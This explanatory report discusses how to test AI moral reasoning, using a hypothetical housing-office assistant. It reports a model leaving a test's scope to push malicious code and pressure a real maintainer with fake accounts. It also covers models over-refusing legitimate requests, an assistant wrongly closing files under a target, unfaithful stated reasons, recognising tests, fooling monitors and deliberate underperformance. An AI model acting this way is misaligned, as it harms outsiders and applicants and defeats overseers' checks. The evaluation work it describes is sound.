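At rung 4 the child uses an inhaler every day, and at rung 5 she has also needed emergency treatment. The model usually ranks the child ahead of the crowded family at rung 4 but behind it at rung 5, although she is sicker. If it also ranks rung 5 as more urgent than rung 4 in a direct comparison, its rankings form a loop.

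Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, keeping the right order in 80% of its 3,000 sets of seven. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did so in 59%. When models compared rungs directly, they were right about 97% of the time, so they recognised the order but did not always keep to it. Reasoning raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model from 25% to 58% but lowered GLM-4.5 from 80% to 71%. Models with reasoning were most coherent about life and species, at 89%, and least about personal freedom, at 39%.

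The test is strict because a fall of one win counts as a failure. If a model were evenly split at two neighbouring rungs and its choices were independent, its wins would fall between them by chance 44% of the time. Most of the models' choices were close to unanimous, which limits this problem. The statements were also fairly arbitrary and covered much more than ethics.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models choices between competing moral values. Even after allowing for random variation in the answers, the models' decisions often fitted no consistent ranking. This is not always a fault, since a thoughtful person may put loyalty first in one setting and fairness first in another. It would be a fault in the housing assistant, because the office has published which of its duties take priority.

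### Shared values and applied norms

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to most of these tests in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*. They argue that researchers mainly measure which values a model shares with people, and seldom test whether it can apply norms to cases. The paper separates the *value problem*, which is to predict how a population's judgements on a question are distributed, from the *norm problem*, which is to produce a judgement together with a justification that validly derives it from a moral theory's principles and the relevant facts.

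A model could match public opinion on every question without producing one valid argument. Systems that share values can also make different decisions. Two assistants might both treat fairness as very important, while one ranks households on a waiting list by need and the other by how long they have waited. The assistants would get the same score on a questionnaire about values, although their rankings could be nearly opposite.

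*MoReBench* comes closer to addressing the norm problem because it scores reasoning. Kierans and colleagues object that it has no agreed account of what each moral theory requires, so a low score could mean that a model misunderstood a norm or that it misapplied one. They add that the length-corrected score can reward short answers that reveal little reasoning.

The same group's trial shows how hard the norm problem is to measure. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026) tested twelve models on arguments from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asking them to supply either the conclusion or the premises. It scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of a possible 1.

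Much of this poor result came from the format. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to supply raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. Removing the source text barely lowered the models' scores and often raised them, so the models were probably recalling well-known arguments. No human took the test, so nobody knows what a good score would be. The objection is a sound criticism of existing tests, but there is not yet good evidence that current models apply norms badly.

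An operator has an advantage here over researchers who study general ethics. Kierans and colleagues want experts to write down what each theory requires, and the housing office has already done this for its own norms. Suppose an applicant tells the assistant that her cousin moved in last week. Under the office's norms, the assistant must keep this confidential unless someone is in danger or she admits to a false claim. No one is in danger and her form was true when she signed it, so the assistant should keep her confidence and advise her to update the form. A model that values only honesty might report her. The tester can mark both the decision and the steps that lead to it.

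### A paired test for the housing assistant

The office can now put together its own test:

1. *Write new cases.* Caseworkers invent files in the style of real ones, put the important facts in plain words among ordinary paperwork, and keep the files away from the developer.
2. *Agree on what matters.* Before any testing, two caseworkers separately mark each planned change as relevant or irrelevant.
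3. *Change one fact at a time*, and leave the rest of the file as it was.
4. *Run each version repeatedly*, with the instructions and answer format that the assistant will have at work.
5. *Score the decision and the reasons separately*, using criteria that caseworkers have also tried to meet.

One file might describe a mother and her six-year-old daughter in a one-bedroom flat. The girl has asthma and spent two nights in hospital this winter. A repair log records untreated damp in the bedroom. The mother cleans a bakery at night. The assistant has to decide whether to mark the household as urgent.

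In the relevant change, the log records that the landlord fixed the damp last month and that an inspector found the bedroom dry. The girl is still ill, but the flat is no longer making her worse, so the case for an urgent move is weaker.

*The irrelevant change.* The damp is still there, but the mother now cleans a law court, for the same hours and pay.

Suppose the assistant marks the original file as urgent in 18 of 20 runs. The two changes can then produce four results:

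| Urgent after the damp is cured | Urgent after the workplace changes | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 18 of 20 | The decision follows the relevant fact and ignores the other, as it should |
| 3 of 20 | 6 of 20 | The assistant takes account of the damp, but something irrelevant also sways it |
| 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | The assistant is steady but misses or ignores the relevant fact, perhaps because it reacts to any mention of asthma |
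| 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 | The assistant ignores the relevant fact and follows the irrelevant one, so its correct decisions elsewhere may be luck |

The assistant in the third row would pass a test that made only the irrelevant change, and the assistant in the second row would pass a test that made only the relevant one. Some real systems show the pattern in the third row. In a test that Lazar describes, users asked for help getting round a rule, and OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved to be followed.

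The assistant's stated reasons help to locate a fault. In the third row, if it still writes that the bedroom is damp, it missed the new entry in the log. If it notes that the damp has gone but marks the household as urgent anyway, it found the fact but gave it too little weight. If it had also named the damp as its main reason in the original file, that explanation probably did not describe how it reached the decision. This comparison is the best check the office has for imitated reasoning.

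A third version of the file could record the damp but leave out whether the landlord had treated it, in which case the assistant should ask. An assistant that always gives a verdict has failed to notice that it lacks the fact the decision depends on.

With 20 runs of each version, chance can produce differences of up to about 30 percentage points, so the office should run unclear pairs again. More runs of one pair don't show how the assistant handles other files. A system that reacted only to the word "dry" would also give the first-row result, so the office needs several dozen pairs that change different facts, including some where the change should make a household *more* urgent. If it plans to file the assistant's first draft, it should also count how often a single run goes wrong, because looking only at the majority result of 20 runs would hide those errors.

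The two caseworkers will disagree about some changes, such as whether it matters that a grandmother nearby could take the girl in. The office should keep these pairs but not mark either decision as wrong. It can still check that the assistant decides the same way each time and gives a reason the office's list allows. If the disagreement affects many households, the housing committee should settle it before the assistant ranks anyone.

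## Testing whether a system acts on the reasons it recognises

The test with the damp bedroom can show that the assistant's decisions depend on the relevant facts. But in that test the assistant only had to decide. At work it also has files to finish, and the right decision may slow it down. If a caseworker asks whether to close the file of an applicant who never received the office's letter, the assistant may correctly answer no. It might still close that file an hour later because a manager wants the backlog cleared.

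A test question points out the moral issue, but during a long task the assistant has to notice it unprompted. Training also rewards models for getting results, and *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that post-training feedback can teach a model to cheat by rewarding winning over respect for stated or implied limits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for such behaviour. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* describes finding out whether a model *will* misbehave, given the chance, as a significantly harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do.

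### Measuring the gap

A tester can measure the difference between a system's judgement and its conduct in five steps:

1. Bring the system to the point in a realistic task where it has to choose, with the records and instructions it would have at work.
2. Make two copies of the system at that point.
3. Ask one copy whether the action would be right.
4. Let the other copy carry on with the task, in which doing the right thing makes the goal harder to reach.
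5. Repeat the task without that cost.

The tester needs two copies of the system because questioning the same copy before it acts would remind it of the issue, and questioning it afterwards might prompt an excuse. The last step shows whether pressure caused the bad behaviour, since a system that behaves just as badly when nothing is at stake has some other fault.

Let *J* be the share of runs in which the system says the action would be wrong, and *R* the share in which it refrains. The gap is *J* − *R*. A large positive gap means that the system often does what it calls wrong. A negative gap means that it refrains from actions it considers acceptable, as an over-cautious system would. The calculation makes sense only if the question and the task concern the same action, which is difficult to arrange.

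### Condemning an act but helping with it

Some acts harm nobody but still strike most people as wrong, and people who condemn them often struggle to say why. Psychologists call this *moral dumbfounding*. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested three OpenAI models on such scenarios. The models condemned the acts slightly less than people did, and their judgments of how wrong an act was depended on how much it would bother someone, not on how harmful it was.

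In a second study, GPT-5 could both judge requests and act on them. It consistently condemned the acts but frequently helped users who asked for help with them. It always refused a control request in which the user stated a malicious purpose. The study treats it as a central limitation that the model's moral evaluations did not reliably constrain its actions.

Proper respect for the user's choice could also explain GPT-5's conduct. A caseworker may disapprove of an applicant who spends her savings on a lavish wedding while she waits for a flat, but should still help her with the form. Helping with an act one thinks is wrong is inconsistent only if one also thinks one should not help. GPT-5's refusal of the malicious request fits this explanation, because that request threatened someone else. For harmless acts, respect is at least as plausible an explanation as weak principles, so the study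 is poor evidence of a lack of integrity. It is better evidence that a model's opinion of an act does not predict whether the model will help with it.

The housing office should therefore ask the assistant, "Would it be right for *you* to close this file now?" rather than whether offices in general should close files early, which would measure something else.

### Recognising a bad rule but refusing to help

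Models can also fall short in the opposite direction, by recognising a good reason to help and refusing anyway. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested this with 1,290 invented requests for help in getting around a rule. In most cases the rule did not deserve compliance, for one of four reasons:

- Whoever made the rule had no right to make it.
- The rule itself was unjust or absurd, such as a housing association's equal charge on every home for a pool that only the expensive homes can use.
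- Someone was applying a reasonable rule unfairly.
- The user's situation clearly justified an exception.

The remaining cases served as a control, in which the rule was sound and a model should have refused. The researchers collected replies from 18 model versions from seven families, and another model sorted the replies.

The models gave usable help with 24.6% of the requests about bad rules and 4.2% of those about sound ones. They therefore distinguished between the two to some extent, but usually failed to help even when the rule did not deserve compliance. Danger does not explain this, because they still failed to help in 59.6% of the cases that needed no hazardous knowledge. They considered whether the rule's flaw undermined it in 57.5% of their replies about bad rules and in more than half of their refusals.

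The families differed widely:

- *GPT-5.4.* Its five versions helped with only 8% to 11% of the requests about bad rules, and letting the model reason first made no difference. Lazar blames OpenAI's Model Spec, which in his view tells models to defer to authority.
- *Grok-4.* It helped with 58% of the requests about bad rules, but also with 33.5% of those about sound ones.
- *Claude and Gemini.* They did best at telling the two kinds of rule apart, though no model combined frequent help against bad rules with firm refusals on sound ones.

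Pattison and colleagues call Grok-4 permissive and deny that it discriminates better than the other models. That denial is open to some argument, because Grok-4 helped users evade bad rules more often than sound ones by 24.5 percentage points, slightly more than the average difference of about 20. But it helped evade bad rules less than twice as often as sound ones, while the models as a whole did so nearly six times as often. An operator whose rules protect other people should look first at how often Grok-4 helped evade sound rules, which was 33.5% of the time, because at that rate a third of the attempts to evade such a rule would succeed.

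The headline figure of 75.4% probably overstates the gap between recognition and action. It includes replies that offered sympathy, information or a route of appeal but did not help the user break the rule. The sorting model was also more likely than human reviewers to classify a reply as considering the rule's flaw. Finally, a refusal can reflect a judgement that it is better to challenge an unjust rule than to evade it.

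A public office's assistant is often right to point an applicant to an appeal, but not to refuse to discuss the matter. For example, caseworkers may customarily ask families from one housing estate for a second proof of income. If an applicant asks how to avoid sending one, the assistant should tell her that the published rules do not require it. An assistant that defends every demand the office makes would tell her to comply.

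### An attack that the model itself called harmful

The clearest evidence of a gap comes from an incident in July 2026. UK AISI was testing how well models could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the simulation, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

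One possible excuse was that the model thought everyone involved was part of the exercise. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted the institute's researchers as still unsure how far the model had believed this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later investigated the question for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using the two-copy method. Systems on long tasks periodically replace their working record with a summary to avoid running out of room. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Some copies of the model then continued the task in a simulation, while others answered questions about it.

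After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its task. But the copies that continued the task still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An explicit ban therefore worked far better than evidence of harm. With so few samples, the true attack rate under the ban could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

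Of the six other models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The wording of the question mattered here too, as the gap was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

The models' written reasoning suggests two ways a sound judgement can fail to guide conduct. The first is that the issue often never came up. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. The second is bad reasoning. When Mythos 5 did consider who the maintainer was, it often argued badly. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such tools. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid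 argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest mistakes would probably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to finish the task. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect what actually drives a model.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was a fluke. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it stopped short:

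| Model | Tried to deliver the code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

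GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail. It might therefore behave worse where an attack is easier, and a tester who recorded only the rates would miss this.

Anthropic's own replays match the institute's findings. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, when replayed from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) quotes the company as finding it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". Anthropic added that its newer models are less likely to act this way.

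The company also pointed out that the test ran without the safeguards it uses on its general-release models. In The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, it says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour at once, but accepts that the underlying failures may not be limited to security tests. Monitoring may be less dependable than the company's claim suggests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, in which one of its monitors would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's bad arguments made its actions look acceptable.

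Other tests have had better results. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, checked whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. The size of the gap between recognising a reason and acting on it evidently depends on the model and the task, so an operator cannot apply a figure from a security test to case handling.

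### Pressure, long tasks and no observer

Järviniemi and colleagues compared eight models and found attack rates ranging from 0% to 60% among Anthropic's models and from 0% to 32% among OpenAI's. Because models from the same developer can differ this much, the housing office needs results for the exact model it will use.

A rate of misconduct does not show whether the model knew that it was doing wrong. To test integrity, the office also needs the model's judgement of the same act. It can then vary three conditions and see whether the gap grows:

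- *Pressure.* The assistant handles the same files with no target, with a target it can easily meet, and with one it is about to miss.
- *Length.* The same file comes up early in a day's work in some runs and after 150 others in the rest.
- *Observation.* In half the runs, the instructions say that a caseworker will read every decision that day. In the other half, they say that nobody will look until the next quarter.

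A long task can distort a system's judgement as well as its conduct. As the security task went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. If the assistant similarly concludes during the day, without evidence, that silent applicants have lost interest, its answers will match its actions, and comparing the two will not reveal the error. The tester should put the same question to a fresh copy of the assistant that has only the file. The tester should also check the assistant's own summaries, because if one shortens "letter returned undelivered" to "no reply", later steps will rely on the wrong fact.

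### A target for closing files

Suppose a manager at the housing office adds a line to the assistant's instructions saying that the team must close forty files a day and that open files count against the team. Closing a file takes the household off the list. The office's rules allow the assistant to close a file for missing papers only if the applicant received the request for them.

A tester writes 200 different files in which a payslip is missing. Each contains a sign that the request never arrived, such as a returned envelope or an old address. When the assistant opens a file, the tester makes two copies. One answers whether it would be right to close the file now, and the other carries on working towards the target. The invented results are:

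| | Closed the file | Kept it open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said closing would be wrong | 58 | 130 | 188 |
| Said closing would be acceptable | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 66 | 134 | 200 |

The assistant said that closing would be wrong in 94% of the runs but kept the file open in only 67%, so the gap is 27 percentage points. Its margin of error depends on the runs in which answer and conduct disagree. With *b* = 58, *c* = 4 and *n* = 200, the 95% margin is

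1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

which comes to 6.7 points. The true gap therefore probably lies between about 20 and 34 points. The formula treats the files as independent, so if the tester had merely reworded ten basic files, the margin would be wider.

The office should also report that the assistant closed 58 (31%) of the 188 files it had said it should not close. The gap alone can hide contradictions, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. If the assistant closed thirty files it had said it should not close, and left open thirty it had said it should close, the gap would be zero despite sixty disagreements.

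To find out how much the target contributes, the tester runs the same files without it. If the assistant now closes only 14 of the 200, the target accounts for 26 of the 33 percentage points of wrongful closures. The assistant should have resisted the target, since the office ranked its day-to-day instructions below equal treatment and the applicant's interests. But the target caused most of the wrongful closures, and the manager could easily change it to count only files in which someone has confirmed that the applicant received the request.

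The office can also forbid the closures outright and have its software block them when a letter has come back. Adding a paragraph about what happens to families who lose their place might not help much, given how Mythos 5 responded to evidence of harm.

### When the system recognises the test

Suppose the office makes these changes, writes 200 new files, and finds no wrongful closures. By the rule of three, the office can be 95% confident that the wrongful closure rate is below about 1.5%. That conclusion holds only if the assistant behaves at work as it did in the test.

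A system's suspicions can distort a test in either direction. It may behave better than it would at work if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, but worse if it suspects that nothing around it is real and concludes that nobody can get hurt.

Both problems affected the eight-model comparison. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while Anthropic's later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the later models attacked less because they were better aligned or because they recognised the test. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's claim that its newer models behave better. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate of 32% may be too high.

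A system's belief that it is in a simulation does not excuse misconduct, because the belief may be false. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which evaluators told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says the test is simulated.

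Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the system recognises the test. Suppose the assistant recognised the housing test in 160 of the 200 runs and would never close a file wrongly while it thought someone was testing it. Only the other 40 runs then provide information about its conduct at work, and the upper limit on wrongful closures rises from 1.5% to about 7%. The office cannot know exactly how many tests the assistant recognised. When researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what its task had been for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, compared with 2% in its unprompted reasoning. Some of that difference may arise because the question makes a test seem more likely, but a system can also recognise a test without writing that down.

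More realistic files help, so the office can base them on real ones, with names and details changed, and mix them into an ordinary day's work. It should also monitor the assistant's work on real cases. At first, the office could let the assistant only propose closures and have a caseworker confirm each one. Later, a caseworker could check a random sample of 100 closures a month and reopen any file the assistant closed wrongly.

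If six of those 100 closures were wrong and none of the 200 in the test was, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If the true error rate were the same in both, all six errors would fall in the live sample only about once in 800 times. Either the assistant had recognised the test, or real files contain something that the test files left out. Either way, the office should stop letting the assistant close files until it knows which.

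## Justifying reliance to the people who depend on the system

Suppose the housing office has run its tests, fixed the faults they uncovered, and is now satisfied with the assistant. The man at place 212 has seen none of the results. He could ask the office for three different things:

- *Evidence that the system will behave well.* He may want to know how often it gets cases like his wrong. The developer owes the office its test results and known faults. The office owes applicants and the public an honest account of how the assistant performs on the office's own files.
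- *Reasons for a particular decision.* He may want to know why he is 212th. The caseworker who signed the ranking owes him an answer.
- *A ground for the system's role.* He may want to know why the assistant has any part in deciding who gets a flat, and who chose the rules it applies. The council owes him this answer, because it runs the office and decides what its staff may delegate.

A man ranked 212th could not learn why he has that place from an accuracy rate of 99%. Even if the office explained his place in a clear letter, it would still have to show that it has the right to use the assistant.

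### Who may set the rules

Contractualists base rules on agreement. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, a principle is acceptable only if nobody subject to it could reasonably reject it. To apply this test, we compare the strongest complaint anyone would have against the principle with the strongest complaint anyone would have against each alternative. If a housing office ranks applicants by need, a healthy household may wait for years. If it ranks them by date of application, a child with asthma may spend those years in a damp bedroom. The child's complaint is stronger, so the healthy household cannot reasonably reject ranking by need.

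Scanlon's test suits people who never chose the system, because it applies whether or not they agreed to anything. The man at place 212 could reasonably reject a principle under which the assistant prompts online applicants for medical evidence and nobody prompts him, since writing to everyone would put little burden on the office. But somebody has to judge which complaints are reasonable, and an office that does so alone is judging complaints against itself.

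In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use a different version of contractualism, in which self-interested people join an agreement because each expects to be better off with it. They think much of their account would also work with Scanlon's test. Finding the ideal agreement usually takes more time and information than anyone has, so they want AI systems to approximate it. The affected people can negotiate in person, or a system can simulate their negotiation or apply a rule that earlier negotiations produced. Real negotiation takes the most resources and comes closest to the ideal.

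To compare arrangements, Levine and colleagues suggest the *Nash product*, named after the mathematician John Nash:

Δ*u*₁(*x*) × Δ*u*₂(*x*) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*)

Here Δ*uᵢ*(*x*) is how much person *i* gains from arrangement *x*, compared with having no agreement. The system should choose the method with the highest expected product after subtracting the method's cost. For example, phoning an applicant about the stairs in her building is worthwhile if the office expects her answer to improve the outcome by more than the call costs.

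Levine and colleagues tried this on 240 cases that an AI agent might meet. In half of them, strict rule-following would block something that everyone involved would accept, such as opening a protected file that belongs to a research collaborator nobody can reach. Models told to follow rules gave short answers but often got these hard cases wrong. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose their method first stayed accurate with less text. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, so the experiment shows that models can reason this way on request, but not whether the people in such cases would agree.

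Suppose the formula is used to allocate a scarce flat that is worth 10 to a household with a sick child and 4 to a healthy household. If the first household gets it with probability *p*, the product is 10*p* × 4(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. The result is a coin toss, and it would be the same even if the flat were worth 100 to the sick child's family.

If the two households negotiated *before* knowing whose child would fall ill, ranking by need would win. Each could expect a gain of 5 from it (half of 10), compared with 3.5 from a coin toss. The result depends on what the parties know about themselves, which the formula does not specify.

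Simulated negotiation has a further weakness for people who never use the system. Levine and colleagues would let a system fill gaps in its model of each person with reasonable assumptions. Paper applicants' files contain the least information, so the assistant would assume the most about the people least able to correct it. Levine and colleagues consider real negotiation most important in new situations with many parties, and mention citizens' assemblies as an example. In the housing office, people should negotiate the list of duties and the assistant should only apply it.

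Lazar, who co-wrote that paper, also favours *public reason*, an idea associated with Rawls. Anyone who exercises public power must justify it with reasons that citizens of different religions and moral outlooks can all accept. The office may cite illness and overcrowding, but not a belief that married couples deserve homes more. This standard protects the man at place 212 because he is a citizen, even though he never became a user. It also rules out a ranking that depends on patterns nobody can put into words, however accurate, because the office would have no reason to offer him. However, several rankings could meet the standard, since an official could defend need, waiting time or a lottery in terms every citizen could accept.

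Steingrüber and Baum's *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) compares two ways of choosing a system's rules: deferring to experts in ethics or letting the people affected decide. Reasonable people disagree about what is right, so nobody can simply prove that a set of rules is correct. Defenders of the democratic approach want to justify the rules politically instead, as legitimate because everyone affected had a say in them.

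One argument for a vote is that large groups tend to get things right. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right about 98% of the time. That falls to about 2% if each voter is right only 40% of the time. Real voters also influence one another, so their judgments aren't independent. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the theorem also applies to a panel of experts.

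They find an argument from coercion more promising. Suppose a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat because of its developer's values. A customer who can easily switch to another assistant, or walk to the shop, is still free. If that assistant were the only practical way to buy food, the developer would be forcing its values on people. One remedy is to make sure people always have a choice of systems, and experts could then set the rules for each. This remedy fails for the housing office because it keeps the only list for its forty flats. The man at place 212 has nowhere else to go, so the office owes him a justification that a supermarket would not owe its customers.

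A vote alone would not provide a justification, because online applicants outnumber those who applied on paper and could outvote them. Steingrüber and Baum add that the rules of a democratic procedure, such as equal votes, also need a justification. People who disagree deeply may also agree on so little that someone else has to decide the rest. Expert knowledge is not enough either. A doctor can say how much damp harms a child with asthma, but that does not settle how the child's claim compares with an overcrowded family's.

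Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither approach is enough and suggest combining them, for instance by dividing the work of identifying reasons, weighing them and reaching a verdict. The housing office could ask applicants which facts should count, and visit a random sample of those who applied on paper. Doctors and building inspectors could advise on how serious each fact is. The elected housing committee could then set the priorities in public, after asking what the worst-placed household would object to. This gives the man at place 212 the best available justification for relying on the system, because it doesn't depend on his having chosen anything and he can vote the committee out.

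Public approval of the technology is a much weaker justification. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across five studies, people rated AI more favourably than humans at upholding rules others had already set, because they saw no ulterior motives in AI. But a system can serve the motives of whoever instructs it, as the assistant did when a manager's target led it to close files wrongly. An applicant who prefers the assistant because it has no motives of its own may be overlooking the motives of the people who instruct it.

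### Explanation and justification

After the council settles the rules, each applicant can still ask about their own case. An explanation is an account of why something was done, while a justification gives reasons why it was right or permissible. "A clerk entered your form three weeks late" might explain why the man is 212th, but would not justify it. "Your flat is dry and has enough bedrooms, and everyone above you has a more urgent need under the published rules" would, if true, justify his place. He is entitled to both, because the explanation may reveal a mistake that he could not see from the justification.

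Malle and Scheutz expect a robot to justify its actions to people who object, as part of its moral communication. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* tested whether such justifications help. In three experiments with 3,596 participants, a robot faced two conflicting norms and had to break one. Justifications, which named the norms and values that the robot's action upheld, reduced disapproval and restored trust more than mere explanations did. This was true even for participants who disagreed with the robot's choice. They still blamed it for the act, but credited it with being able to make trustworthy decisions in general.

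Smaller studies are broadly consistent with this. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) compared three kinds of answer a robot might give about norms in a shop. The 89 participants found the answers from the researchers' method easier to understand than both alternatives. The kind of answer also affected trust, although the difference between the researchers' method and one of the alternatives was not quite statistically significant.

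People who tried Delphi, a system trained to answer moral questions, rated its moral competence highly and considered it trustworthy, but they hesitated to rely on such systems in future. Delphi's main shortcoming, giving verdicts without justifying them, is a plausible cause, though people may have had other doubts too.

Some justifications reduce trust. Vonasch and co-authors (2026) repeated an experiment in which someone offers a stranger a cookie and two dollars, explaining that they have already eaten cookies with friends. When a robot gave this explanation, participants found it implausible. They suspected bad intentions or hidden risks, trusted the robot less and accepted the offer less often. A housing assistant that wrote "I know how hard waiting can be" might have the same effect. It is better for the letter to cite the rules and the facts in the file.

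People also find some conduct hard to justify. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, participants who read about a robot hiding something about itself, such as an ability, offered fewer justifications than those who read about other deceptions. They were more likely to hold someone besides the robot responsible. The office should therefore tell applicants from the start that an AI system drafts the ranking. If the man at place 212 finds out later, a good explanation of his place may not restore his trust.

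Past conduct may also matter. In a Dutch experiment, explaining an error restored people's trust in a partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining a deliberate choice restored only their trust in its ability. The results were the same for human and robotic partners. An office that overlooked someone by mistake may therefore regain his trust more easily than one that chose not to write to him to save money.

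### When the stated reasons did not produce the decision

All these studies measure whether people trust a system, and a persuasive letter can lead people to trust a system more than it deserves. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) gave 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages on why an act was or was not wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair and a university student the other, but participants did not yet know that AI was involved. They rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every quality, including trustworthiness, although the researchers had picked the best of the students' answers. The researchers worry that people may accept harmful moral guidance uncritically. GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models are probably at least as persuasive.

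Recent evidence gives good reason to doubt that a model's stated reasons are what caused its actions. When researchers investigated Mythos 5's attack on a software project, every invalid argument they found supported the convenient belief that the project's maintainer was not a real person. A reader who saw only the written reasoning would have thought that this belief led to the attack, when the goal of finishing the task may have produced the belief. The incident doesn't show how often explanations in housing letters are false, but an office should not assume that this is rare.

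Some philosophers reply that people can trust a model whose decisions are justifiable even if nobody can explain them. An explanation has to identify the reasons that actually led to the decision, which a complex model may be unable to supply. A justification needs only reasons that support the decision, and anyone can check those against the facts and the rules.

The reply works for a single decision. If the man's flat is dry and 211 households have more urgent needs, he is in the right place however the assistant arrived at it. The reply is weaker as a reason to rely on the assistant next year. System A, which relied on the doctor's letter, could have produced a sound justification for every correct decision in its test and would still have failed once misleading cases became common. An unfaithful justification also hides the information a person needs for an appeal. If the man was actually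 placed 212th because a letter was missing, he should send one, but he wouldn't learn that from a justification about dry walls.

The office can check the assistant's stated reasons in two ways:

- *Remove the reason*, as in the paired test with the damp bedroom. Suppose a tester removes the overcrowding from 100 files where the assistant gave it as the main reason, and the household keeps its place in 30. In those 30 the stated reason probably did not matter, unless the file contained another reason that was sufficient by itself. A caseworker has to read them to find out.
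- *Reverse the decision.* The tester swaps two households whose order caseworkers agree on and asks the assistant to justify the wrong order. If caseworkers who see only the letters cannot pick out the wrong ones, a convincing letter is no evidence of a correct decision.

Even with a good result, some letters would give false reasons. The office can avoid depending on these reasons by having a caseworker work out each contested place in the ranking from the published rules and the facts in the file. If she reaches the same place, she signs the letter, which now gives her own reasons. If she cannot, the office should correct the ranking before it writes to anyone.

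### What an assurance argument contains

A sound letter about one household is little evidence about the other 899. To justify relying on the system for all of them, the office needs an *assurance argument*, which sets out why a system is fit for a stated use. It has four parts: a claim precise enough to be proved wrong, the evidence for it, the known gaps in that evidence, and the conditions of use under which the claim holds.

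AI companies have begun to publish similar arguments about catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that there is a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

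According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and may understand better than expected how staff monitor them. The company adds that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. Each of these possibilities weakens evidence that Anthropic uses elsewhere in its argument.

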